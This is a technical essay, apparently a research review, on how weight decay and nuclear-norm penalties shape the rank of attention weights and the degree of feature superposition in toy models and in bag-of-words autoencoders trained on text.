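Leave rotary encoding aside for a moment and stack the eight query matrices of a group into one tall factor. Multiplied by the shared keys, it gives a tall matrix that contains all eight QK products. The two-matrix identity applies to this stack as a whole:

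minimum of ½(‖W_Q1‖² + ... + ‖W_Q8‖² + ‖W_K‖²) = the nuclear norm of the stacked products.

At the minimum, the squared norm of the shared keys equals the sum of the squared norms of all eight query matrices. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) uses the same rule to rebalance weights in models with grouped queries, treating the query heads and their key head as one unit.

Stacking changes which features incur a low penalty. Suppose eight heads each attend to tokens with some feature, such as being a proper noun, at strength 1. If every head has its own keys, the total nuclear norm is 8. If the heads share keys and use the same key direction, the stack has only one nonzero singular value, so its nuclear norm is √8, or about 2.8. If they instead respond to eight perpendicular features, the stack has eight singular values of 1, and the nuclear norm is still 8.

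Sharing keys also lowers the survival threshold for directions that several heads use. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as one head starts using a direction. A head with its own keys keeps the direction only if g is above λ. When eight heads share keys and would benefit equally from the same key direction, the singular value of the combined gradient is √8 times g, so the direction survives if g is above about 0.35λ. Weight decay therefore favours features useful to several heads in a group over equally strong features useful to only one.

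When heads share keys and one head already uses a key direction, others can use it weakly with almost no added penalty. If the first head uses it at strength 1 and a second at strength 0.1, the singular value rises from 1 to √1.01, an increase of only 0.005. With separate keys, the second head would add 0.1. The added penalty grows with the square of the weak head's strength, as it does for a single matrix, so there is no minimum strength a head must exceed to use the direction. Individual heads can therefore keep many small singular values, and averaging their pseudo-ranks may miss a low-rank structure in the group.

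With rotary encoding, the penalty on a group becomes a sum over pairs of dimensions. Each term is the norm of all eight heads' query weights for a pair times the norm of the shared key weights for that pair. The penalty is still lower when heads use the same dimensions, but it now acts on whole pairs instead of singular directions.

The value side is simpler, because there is no rotary embedding between W_V and W_O. As *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, all heads in a group share one free rotation of their values. The penalty is the nuclear norm of the stacked OV products, and it favours content that several heads copy. This might help explain why the OV rank of individual Llama-2 heads stayed so high, but it can't explain the similar result in OLMo-2-1B, where each head has its own values.

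### Normalised queries and keys remove the weights' scale

OLMo-2 divides its queries and keys by their typical size before taking dot products, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large during training. Because of this division, doubling W_Q leaves the scores unchanged. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) works out how this affects weight decay.

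If multiplying W_Q by a constant never changes the loss, the dot product of the gradient with W_Q is zero. At a stationary point of the L2-penalised loss, the gradient must equal −λW_Q. Taking the dot product of both sides with W_Q gives 0 = −λ‖W_Q‖², so there is no stationary point with non-zero W_Q. Decay keeps shrinking W_Q by the same fraction in every direction, so only the loss can change the ratios between its singular values.

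The nuclear-norm identity's other premise, that the scores depend only on W_QᵀW_K, also no longer holds, because the length of each query depends on W_Q alone. A change to both factors that preserves their product can now change the scores.

In practice, weights under AdamW settle at a typical size of about √(η/2λ), where the noise in Adam's steps balances the decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) derives the same dependence on η and λ for other optimisers with decoupled decay, assuming that updates become independent of the weights. A step of size η then changes the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ) of their size. At OLMo-2's peak learning rate of η = 0.0004, that would be about 0.9% for λ = 0.1 and 2.8% for λ = 1.0.

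In a normalised layer, stronger decay mainly makes the weights rotate faster and lose their random starting values sooner. This could lower the rank indirectly if the loss keeps reinforcing only a few directions. Because this is not the mechanism in the theorem, the halved QK rank in OLMo-2 is weak evidence for a nuclear-norm effect at this scale.

OLMo-2 normalises the output of each attention layer, which makes the overall scale of its OV products irrelevant too. This weakens the OV product as a test, even though each head has its own values and no rotation acts between the factors. Llama-2 does not normalise this output. Its sudden drop in OV rank could be a threshold effect, if most directions have about the same support from the data and therefore disappear together. Since the models' performance also fell sharply, a general failure of training is just as plausible.

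### Penalising singular values directly

Researchers who want low rank need not rely on this side effect. They can penalise the nuclear norm of each weight matrix directly.

Li's version, Low-Rank Decay, is designed for normalised layers. It replaces the matrix W = USVᵀ in the decay step with UVᵀ, which has the same singular directions but sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Because the scale of W can vary widely, the method rescales UVᵀ to have the same Frobenius norm as W. For singular values (3, 1, 0.1) and a decay of 5% per step, ordinary decay gives (2.85, 0.95, 0.095), which keeps their proportions. Low-Rank Decay subtracts about 0.091 from each, giving (2.91, 0.91, 0.009). The smallest value falls from 3.3% of the largest to 0.3%, a change in proportions that normalisation cannot undo.

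Li tested Low-Rank Decay on grokking, the delayed generalisation that also appears in deep linear networks. A two-layer transformer with normalised queries and keys learned addition modulo 97 from part of the addition table. When trained on 40% of the table, the model with Low-Rank Decay answered more than 95% of the unseen sums correctly within 3,000 steps, while the model with ordinary weight decay stayed below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 in the first 500 steps under Low-Rank Decay, but stayed around 25 under ordinary decay.

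Li's explanation is that once the model has memorised the training sums, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. Ordinary decay then only rescales the normalised weights, but Low-Rank Decay continues to change their spectrum. The result fits this explanation, but it comes mainly from one small task, without repeated runs from different random starts. Low-Rank Decay also acted on the MLP matrices, so lower rank in attention may not have caused the improvement. Ordinary decay did succeed when it was strong and the model was trained on more of the table.

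*Spectral Weight Decay* applies a similar update to LLaMA-style language models after each Adam step. It approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which avoids a full singular value decomposition. Compared with no decay, a decay strength of 0.7 in a model with 257 million parameters lowered the average effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10%. For a loss of around 3, this raises perplexity by about 3%.

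Effective rank, the measure used here, is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each taken as a share of their sum. It differs from the measures in the other studies. For singular values (3, 1, 0.1), the effective rank is 1.94, the stable rank that Li uses is 1.11, and the pseudo-rank is two out of three. *Spectral Weight Decay* also measures individual matrices, whereas Han and colleagues measured products of two. The factor of 2.17 in one study and the halving in the other are therefore not the same result.

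Low-rank models can be compressed, because a computer can store a low-rank matrix as two thin ones. At 500 million parameters, if the loss was allowed to rise by up to 4%, models trained with spectral weight decay could be compressed by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 for ordinary decay. The compressed models also ran 1.18 times faster, compared with 1.01 times for ordinary decay, but only when processing large batches.

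In attention, penalising both factors in this way is harsher than it looks. By the two-matrix identity, the nuclear norm of each factor is itself the L2 cost of two further factors. Penalising the nuclear norms of A and B with strength λ therefore has the same effect on their product as an L2 penalty on four matrices:

λ(‖A‖∗ + ‖B‖∗) has a minimum of 2λ Σ √σ over all A and B with ABᵀ = W.

Weak directions should then drop out abruptly and be hard to recover, as in a four-matrix linear network. The match is exact only if the penalty treats each head separately. In practice, both methods treat the query weights of all heads as one matrix, so heads that respond to the same input directions share part of the penalty.

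Applying spectral weight decay only during a short fine-tuning run required much larger strengths than applying it during pretraining, and the loss rose more for the same rank. In one test, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered the effective rank by 15.9% but raised the loss by 2.46%. With the Muon optimiser, the loss rose steeply as the rank fell, even during pretraining.

An experiment with wrong labels shows more clearly what a direct penalty removes. The researchers trained a small network on 3,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing 60% of the labels at random. The network could reduce its training loss further only by memorising individual wrong labels, each of which helps on only one image. With ordinary weight decay, it classified 45.8% of clean test images correctly, about the same as with no decay. With spectral weight decay, it classified 63.6% correctly and memorised fewer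 of the wrong labels. This is the result to expect from the threshold on the loss gradient, which would also remove a true feature that occurred just as rarely.

In the language models, the penalty had little effect on the token embeddings and the output layer. These matrices have to represent 50,304 tokens in at most 1,280 dimensions. Reducing them even to their effective rank sharply lowered the models' quality, so the researchers left them uncompressed.

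## The toy model of superposition: what the penalty charges for

In the toy model of superposition, an L2 penalty depends on the total squared length of the feature vectors, not on how much they overlap. It removes rare features but does not directly discourage the remaining ones from sharing dimensions.

The model is the tied encoder–decoder pair that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial features in 2022. Each feature was zero with some chosen probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress n features into m dimensions and then recover them:

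x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the vector wᵢ that represents feature i, and b holds each feature's bias, a constant added to its read-out. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When all the features were active on every input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it kept all five, as a regular pentagon.

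Elhage and colleagues explained these results as a balance between two terms. For equally important features and no ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the second sum over pairs i ≠ j.

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their vectors overlap. A linear network never gains by representing more than m features. The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference.

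"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports results from ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, with two features and one dimension. The best solution switched abruptly between keeping one feature and keeping both as opposite vectors. For two independent, equally important features, each active with frequency f, dropping one and guessing its average value gives a mean squared error of f/3 − f²/4. Keeping both as opposite vectors causes errors only when both are active, and the average error is f²/3. Sharing the dimension is therefore better when f is below 4/7, or about 57%.

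### The nuclear norm of WᵀW

Because the pair is tied, the L2 penalty involves only one matrix. WᵀW is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values are its eigenvalues, and their sum is the trace. The i-th diagonal entry of WᵀW is ‖wᵢ‖². Therefore

(λ/2)‖W‖² = (λ/2) Σ‖wᵢ‖² = (λ/2) tr(WᵀW) = (λ/2)‖WᵀW‖∗.

The penalty's strength is λ/2, rather than the λ for two separate matrices. The equality holds for every W, and therefore at every step of training, without any balancing.

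The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, which contain the interference, do not affect the trace. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat WᵀW as the network's effective weights from each feature to each read-out. They trained two networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

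Elhage and colleagues used ‖W‖² as a rough count of represented features, since ‖wᵢ‖² is close to 1 for a represented feature and close to 0 for a dropped one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses this count per dimension as a baseline, but notes that the original measure was not meant for superposition in general. Weight decay makes the count less reliable, because two features with squared lengths of 0.5 count as one.

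For feature vectors of fixed length, the penalty is the same whether or not they overlap. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles in two dimensions, WᵀW has singular values (1, 1). If they are opposite each other in one dimension, it has singular values (2, 0). The nuclear norm is 2 in both cases. The table also includes three features at 120° and five in a pentagon. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) derives the singular values for the opposite pair and the triangle.

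| Unit features | Non-zero singular values of WᵀW | Σσ² | Σσ (two factors) | Σσ^(2/3) (three) | Σσ^(1/2) (four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two opposite | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| Three at right angles | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three at 120° | 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.62 | 2.45 |
| Five in a pentagon | 2.5, 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 3.68 | 3.16 |

The nuclear norm is on the boundary between penalties that discourage overlap and penalties that are lower when the same features occupy fewer dimensions. If a network stored WᵀW as a single matrix, an L2 penalty would be of the first kind, because it would be proportional to Σσ². With L ≥ 3 factors, the equivalent Schatten-2/L penalty is of the second kind. The four-factor case arises, for example, when the encoder is a product of two matrices and the decoder is its transpose.

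A deeper factorisation can therefore favour sharing a dimension even when the network has spare ones. With three factors, a loss of half the squared error, and two independent unit features, placing the features opposite each other adds f²/6 to the average error and lowers the penalty by 0.62λ. At λ = 0.001, sharing is better if each feature is active on less than about 6% of inputs. With two factors, sharing does not lower the penalty, so separate dimensions are better whenever they are available.

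Sharing a dimension can also keep a rare feature above the cut-off for three factors. At λ = 0.001, a feature with its own dimension must be active on at least 0.76% of inputs to survive, but each feature in an opposite pair needs to be active on only 0.60%. Both results depend on the ReLU, because without it an active feature would produce an equally strong negative read-out for its partner.

An experiment with small transformers that learned several tasks at once fits this pattern. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), solutions needed about 6.3 directions at a weight decay of 0.3 and about 4.3 at 0.5 or more. These are directions in weight space, so the result is only indirect evidence about features.

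### The frequency below which a feature disappears

The penalty does affect how many features survive. Suppose a feature is active with frequency f, and let q be the average of its squared value when it is active. If we ignore interference and the bias, its read-out is ‖w‖² times its true value. The feature then contributes

½fq(1 − ‖w‖²)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

to the penalised loss. Setting the slope with respect to ‖w‖² to zero gives

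‖w‖² = 1 − λ/(2fq), or 0 if f is at most λ/(2q).

This is the same soft threshold as in the two-matrix network. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, q is 1/3, so the cut-off frequency is 1.5λ. At λ = 0.01, a feature active on 10% of inputs has a squared length of 0.85, one active on 3% has a squared length of 0.5, and the network drops any feature active on 1.5% or less. Doubling a feature's importance halves its cut-off.

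Placing a rare feature opposite another barely changes its cut-off, because the two interfere only when both are active. At λ = 0.01, sharing one dimension is therefore worthwhile for frequencies between about 1.5% and somewhat under 57%. Rare features are the best candidates for superposition because they interfere least, but the penalty also removes them first.

### Tight packing needs longer vectors

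Overlap can raise the penalty indirectly by forcing the vectors to be longer. In a pentagon of unit vectors, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, the read-outs are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, but removing the two positive ones requires a bias of −0.31, which also lowers the correct read-out to 0.69. Restoring it to 1 while keeping the others at zero requires a squared length of 1.45 for each vector and a bias of −0.45. The five features then have a total squared length of 7.2, compared with 5 if each had its own dimension.

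Opposite pairs and triangles have no positive dot products, so they avoid this extra penalty. In m dimensions, at most 2m vectors can have no positive dot products with one another. With more vectors, either some positive interference remains or the vectors must be longer.

This penalty grows quickly when a network memorises its training data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model on limited datasets. With few examples and two dimensions, the model represented the individual examples instead of the features and arranged them as a regular polygon. By the same calculation as for the pentagon, exact recovery needs a squared length per example of about 1.4 with five examples and about 46 with thirty.

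The network may eventually stop memorising because weight decay limits these lengths. If so, stronger decay should make it switch to general features at a smaller dataset size. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, tested this for the paper and found that the switching point did not move. It depended on how often each feature appeared, and came at about ten appearances.

The optimiser may explain why decay had so little effect. Henighan and colleagues used AdamW with the full dataset at every step and let the learning rate fall to zero. This is close to the case Xie and Li analysed, where decay only limits the size of individual weights. The usual decay of 0.01 in these experiments sets that limit at 100, far beyond what the networks need. With large datasets, the network still represented five of its 10,000 features as a pentagon. An L2 penalty of 0.01 would have removed them all, because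 each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs and had small values.

### Varying decay with a thousand features

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. They compressed 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions with decay values from −1 to 1, and varied the feature frequencies from equal to very uneven. The feature vectors' lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so they counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With strong positive decay, the networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones. With negative decay, they represented nearly all 1,000.

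Negative decay here is not ordinary decay with the sign reversed, which would make every vector grow. For a decay value γ below zero, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η|γ|(1/‖wᵢ‖ − 1)wᵢ,

in addition to the step on the loss. This moves each length towards 1 by a fraction η|γ| of the remaining distance. A vector of length 0.5 grows, and one of length 2 shrinks. The total squared length, and therefore the nuclear norm of WᵀW, is drawn towards 1,000. Since the network has at most 100 dimensions, the vectors must overlap. These runs show how superposition affects the loss, but not whether the network would choose it unprompted.

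The formula for the cut-off fails for positive decay because Liu and colleagues used a modified AdamW. When feature frequency was inversely proportional to rank, the most common feature was active on about 13% of inputs. With their loss, an L2 penalty of strength 1 would have made the model drop even that feature.

At positive weight decay, most of the loss comes from the features the network drops. The loss was close to the total frequency of these features times 4/3, their mean squared value when active. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network keeps the m most common features, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1). For other frequency distributions, the loss need not follow a power law.

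When the network represents every feature, the remaining error comes from overlap. The trace gives a lower limit on that overlap, as Shi and colleagues show in their survey. For n unit vectors, WᵀW has a trace of n and at most m non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/m. The diagonal accounts for n of this. The average squared overlap between two vectors is therefore at least

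(n − m)/(m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Doubling the width roughly halves this interference.

Liu and colleagues confirmed the prediction in larger networks with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. At a decay of −1, the loss fell as width to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89 for three frequency distributions. The loss was higher at a decay of 0.1. When α exceeded 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, roughly as 1/m^(2(α − 1)).

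### Partial and full representation

The ten decay values in the main experiment were evenly spaced between −1 and 1, so none was zero. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, covered that case by training the toy model with Adam and no decay. They gave every feature the same importance and, at first, the same frequency.

Narrow networks still divided these identical features into two groups, one with vectors of length around 1 and the other with vectors of almost zero length. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they increased the width, more features joined the first group until it contained every feature, which they call full representation. At every width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so both partial and full representation involve superposition.

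Interference alone can therefore cause a network to drop features. The error from dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width. The error from representing it falls as 1/m and rises with the number of features active at once. If E is the average number of active features, the two errors become comparable at a width of about

m* = E ln(n/E).

With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, this gives 265 dimensions. The trained networks represented all the features at 350 dimensions and above. By the same approximation, a network represents the last feature only at twice the width where that feature's own two errors are equal, because representing it also adds interference to all the others.

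Doubling the number of active features doubles the error well below the critical width and almost quadruples it well above that width, where the error also falls as 1/m. When frequencies are uneven, the network represents common features first and needs a greater width to represent all features.

An L2 penalty would increase the loss by an amount that extra width cannot remove. In the example with 50 active features, each is active on 0.5% of inputs and has a mean squared value of 4/3 when active. With half the squared error as the error term, the cut-off formula implies that a λ above about 0.013 removes every feature, however wide the network is.

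The pull towards length 1 may also have distorted the vector lengths in Liu and colleagues' earlier study, where common features tended to have vectors longer than 1 and rare features had slightly shorter ones. In the later study, which lacked this pull, the more common of the represented features had somewhat shorter vectors. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that common features occupy more of the space and receive less interference, so they need a less negative bias and less extra length to offset that bias. In the earlier study, negative decay probably kept the vectors of rare features from growing as long as they otherwise would have.

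### Superposition in language models trained with decay

Liu and colleagues also looked for superposition in four families of language models, whose models range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlap between the tokens' vectors in the output layer. Every token had a vector of appreciable length, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The width-dependent part of the loss fell as width to the power −0.91.

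Liu and colleagues concluded that language models are in strong superposition. They don't explain why this happens even though the models train with ordinary weight decay, which suppressed superposition in the toy model. Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements concern one interpretation of the output layer and don't establish what makes the loss fall in the whole network.

Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason is the softmax on the output scores. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and 50,000 others have zero vectors, and therefore scores of zero. The correct token gets a probability of only 31%. If the other scores were −5, it would get 98%. Even a rare token needs a non-zero vector so that its score can fall below zero when it is wrong.

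The output layer also lacks the toy model's cut-off. In the toy model, the same vector encodes and decodes a feature, so its gradient is zero when the vector is zero. In a language model, the softmax gives every token some probability, so even a zero output vector receives a gradient. As with any single matrix, decay shortens the vector but does not hold it at zero.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that language models have more room, since about m²/2 vectors can be nearly perpendicular in m dimensions, and this exceeds the vocabulary size in most models. But by this estimate, the toy networks with 45 or more dimensions also had room for 1,000 features, and strong decay still removed most of them.

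The same decay value also acts much more strongly in the smaller toy networks. Their learning rates, summed over all training steps, come to about 100, so a decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight that the data do not support to about 0.005% of its initial size. In Han and colleagues' shorter runs, 73% or more would remain. Longer training reduces this difference.

Negative decay may not have been necessary for superposition in the toy model. With 1,000 features and an average of one active at a time, the formula from Guo and colleagues gives a critical width of about 7, below the narrowest network that Liu and colleagues trained. The formula assumes equal frequencies and many active features, so this is only a rough guide. Repeating the original experiment with zero decay would show whether superposition required negative decay or only the absence of positive decay.

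## Correlated features in text: overlap that saves weight

In most of the toy models above, features were active independently, but words in real text are correlated. If two words often occur together, their vectors can share a direction and each can be shorter, because each adds to the other's read-out. Overlap between correlated features can therefore reduce the L2 penalty, although overlap does not affect the penalty when the vectors' lengths are fixed.

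Prieto and colleagues studied this by training tied encoder–decoder pairs on text, a setting they call bag-of-words superposition. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones and prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every word that occurs in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. It doesn't record word order or how often each word occurs. Every word counts as a feature, so the researchers know all the features in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

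The networks have the toy model's form, ReLU(WᵀWx + b) with m hidden dimensions, and a linear version leaves out the ReLU. There were 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples, and they probably overlap. Hugging Face lists 1,801,350 lines in the dataset's training part. The total number of samples is exactly 19 fewer, which is what you would get if a 20-line window started at every possible line. Neighbouring windows would then share 19 of their 20 lines. If the split was random, almost every validation sample has a near-copy in the training data, so the validation scores are weak evidence of how the networks would perform on new articles.

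### How interference can help

Before any ReLU, the read-out of word i is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ, with the sum over all j ≠ i.

Other active features add interference to each read-out, which is mostly noise when the features are rare and independent. If two words always occur together, both can have the same vector, with a squared length of 1/2. When they occur, each read-out gets 1/2 from its own word and 1/2 from the other, for a total of 1. The squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1, compared with 2 for two unit vectors.

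The same thing happens on a larger scale in a linear autoencoder. Without a penalty, the best WᵀW is the projection onto the m principal directions of the data. If the data vary along no more than m directions, the projection reproduces them exactly once the bias accounts for the averages, and interference supplies the missing fraction 1 − ‖wᵢ‖² of each word's value. Text is only approximately low-rank in this sense, so some error remains.

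A projection onto m directions has m singular values of 1, so ‖W‖² = tr(WᵀW) = m. Storing d features with unit vectors and filtering out the interference gives ‖W‖² = d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, ‖W‖² is 200 with the projection and 10,000 with the unit vectors, so the L2 penalty is 50 times larger with the unit vectors.

This comparison makes the projection look slightly better than it is, because the projection recovers only what varies along 200 directions, while the unit vectors are meant to recover every word. A network could also reach a squared norm of 200 by giving 200 words a dimension each and dropping the other 9,800. Whether shared directions use the same weight better depends on how strongly the words are correlated.

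Suppose ten words each have variance v and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The direction in which all ten rise and fall together has variance 3.7v, and the other nine directions have 0.7v each. With half the squared error as the loss, a tied linear pair keeps a direction only if its variance is above λ/2. At λ/2 = v, the pair would drop all ten words if they were independent, but because they are correlated, it keeps their common direction at 73% of full strength. Leaving the bias aside, a text with all ten words gives each a read-out of 0.73, and a text with only one of them gives all ten a read-out of 0.07, because the pair keeps the words' shared topic but not the differences between them.

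### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues divide superposition into two types by the kind of decoder needed to recover a feature. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder, one without an activation function, can recover it to within a stated error, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. They measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains.

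The toy model's opposite pair is an example of the non-linear type. Shi and colleagues show that for two independent features that are either on or off, the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. If each is on 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder explains about 95%.

To see when a network uses each type, Prieto and colleagues made artificial data with twelve features arranged in a cycle, like months. For each sample, they picked a point on the cycle, blurred it slightly, and made features near that point more likely to be on. The linear autoencoder stored the features according to the principal directions, which form a circle. The ReLU autoencoder did the same when m was below 6. From m = 6 to m = 10, it stored the features in opposite pairs instead and used the ReLU to remove the interference. At m = 12, every feature had its own dimension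 and the features no longer formed a circle.

The switch at width 6 fits the toy model's limit of 2m vectors without positive dot products. But opposite pairs need more weight, since six pairs of unit vectors have a total squared length of 12, while a projection onto six directions has 6. Stronger weight decay should therefore make the network keep the shared directions at larger widths. This experiment didn't vary the decay, so it doesn't test that prediction.

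The arrangement of correlated features also depends on how common they are and how many dimensions the model has. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on three pairs of features, with both members of a pair always active on the same inputs. When the features were rare, the six vectors formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became more common, each pair collapsed into a single direction that represented the sum of the two features but not their difference. When the model had enough dimensions, correlated features ended up nearly at right angles.

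### Clusters of related words

In the text experiments, a ReLU autoencoder with m = 200 placed related words near each other, with visible clusters for verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but reappeared with weight decay. In a longer comparison of decay values 0 and 4, the clusters appeared over a wider range of widths in the networks with decay, as the weight argument predicts.

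However, the evidence for the effect of decay consists mainly of pictures. Prieto and colleagues used UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions, keeping neighbours together where possible. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), clusters on such maps may not be clusters in the original space, and the distances between them can be misleading. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters with two other methods, including t-SNE. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that strongly and very weakly clustered data can produce the same t-SNE plot, so agreement between methods is poor evidence of how strong the clusters are.

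The maps also compare only the directions of the vectors, but the saving in weight is in their lengths. I'd find the squared norm and the singular values of WᵀW at each decay value more convincing.

A decay of 4 is also very strong. With the published batch size and learning rate, the learning rates over training sum to about 16. If the researchers used AdamW here, as they did in some of their other experiments, decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of e^63. In the shorter OLMo-2 run, at the usual decay of 0.1, the factor was about e^0.3. The clusters at m = 200 don't depend on the strong decay, since a narrow layer was enough to produce them.

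The evidence for helpful interference is more direct. "Beatles" is too rare to get a dimension almost to itself. The network barely recovered it when it was the only word in the input, but on validation samples its R² was above 0.5. In 81% of the samples that contained the word, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. Such words also raise its read-out in texts about the band that never use the name, where the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false positive. The network can therefore use both helpful interference and filtering for the same word.

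"Christmas" is more common, and its read-out was 0.2 on its own. Words such as "December" and "Day" brought the read-out closer to 1. Other weather terms improved the reconstruction of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation sample that contained it.

### Which words the network loses

The drawback is that the network reads out a word partly from its context. When an article mentions the Beatles in an unusual setting, the read-out is weak or absent. Weight decay removes the differences between related words first, because they vary least.

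Rare words can therefore end up near words with related meanings even when the network doesn't represent them well. Words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by meaning. At m = 200, the science words divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network recovered many of them only partially. A researcher who found such a cluster in a language model could easily mistake it for evidence that the model distinguishes all the words in it.

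In a network with m = 800, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, requiring an R² of at least 0.5. The network presumably did not recover the other 5,405 words, more than half of the vocabulary, to that standard.

The 522 linear words were the most frequent ones, which makes the count hard to interpret. The definition requires only that a word's vector has some non-zero overlap with another. It therefore includes frequent words that have a dimension almost to themselves as well as words that depend on their neighbours, so the count does not measure helpful interference.

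These losses help explain why weight decay reduced superposition for Liu and colleagues but seemed to encourage it here. An independent feature is lost when its direction is lost, but a correlated word can still have a vector because it projects onto directions that other words support. Overlap then increases while the number of recoverable features may fall. Superposition requires both overlap and recovery, so a tight cluster on a map isn't enough to show that decay increased superposition.

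How strongly words are correlated also depends on the length of the text window. With longer windows, fewer principal directions covered 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. A window of twenty lines is long enough to reveal an article's topic. In much shorter windows, words would be less correlated, and sharing directions would save less weight.

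### The circle of months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, in the correct order. Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months in the encoder weights of a ReLU autoencoder with m = 1,000. They found the same circle without a network, by computing the principal directions of the month columns in the data.

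The circle comes from the pattern of correlations. January shares more samples with December and February than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, each row of the correlation matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves, and the strongest two are usually a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. Plotting month i at (cos 2πi/12, sin 2πi/12) puts the months on a circle in calendar order.

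Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved this for word embeddings, vectors that a simple model learns from how often words occur near each other. Their formulas also matched the geometry in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed all co-occurrences between months, because other seasonal words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August".

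Weight decay can simplify the circle, though the circle does not require it. In a small Wikipedia corpus, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly waves and 0.88 and 0.76 for the waves that repeat twice a year. Suppose a tied pair is trained to fit the matrix with these eigenvalues by minimising half the squared error plus an L2 penalty. The threshold is then λ/2, so any λ between 1.76 and 3.18 would remove the twice-yearly waves and leave only the yearly ones, which form the circle.

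In the autoencoder, the circle of months also had a ripple in a third dimension. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the network kept them well apart. Seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. As the network got wider, the months moved to right angles to one another while the rarer Roman numerals were still in an ordered arrangement.

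Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using non-overlapping windows of ten records. They again found clusters and a circle, which they call a circle of months in the text but of days in the figure caption. The clusters and the month circle also appeared in a small transformer with a weight decay of 0.05. It had to report which words had already occurred, so it was also reconstructing a bag of words. Neither replication tested next-token prediction, and the transformer experiment did not compare different amounts of decay.

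### Shapes that correlation does not explain

Some networks learn circles and maps from uncorrelated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction between two of 1,000 American cities. Each pair of inputs appeared once, so no pair of numbers or cities occurred more often than another.

Their explanation is that these networks store values. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a city's latitude or the sine of an angle. Plotting two coordinates for every city gives a map, even if no features share dimensions. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

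To check that the networks used these values, the researchers removed either the value-coding directions or everything else from the embeddings.

| Task | Full network | Only value directions | Value directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass direction | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

More than 90% of the dimensions were almost unnecessary. The results show that a network can perform a computation using only a few directions, even when its inputs aren't correlated. Weight decay may still have helped produce these directions in the addition network, which was trained with a decay of 4.

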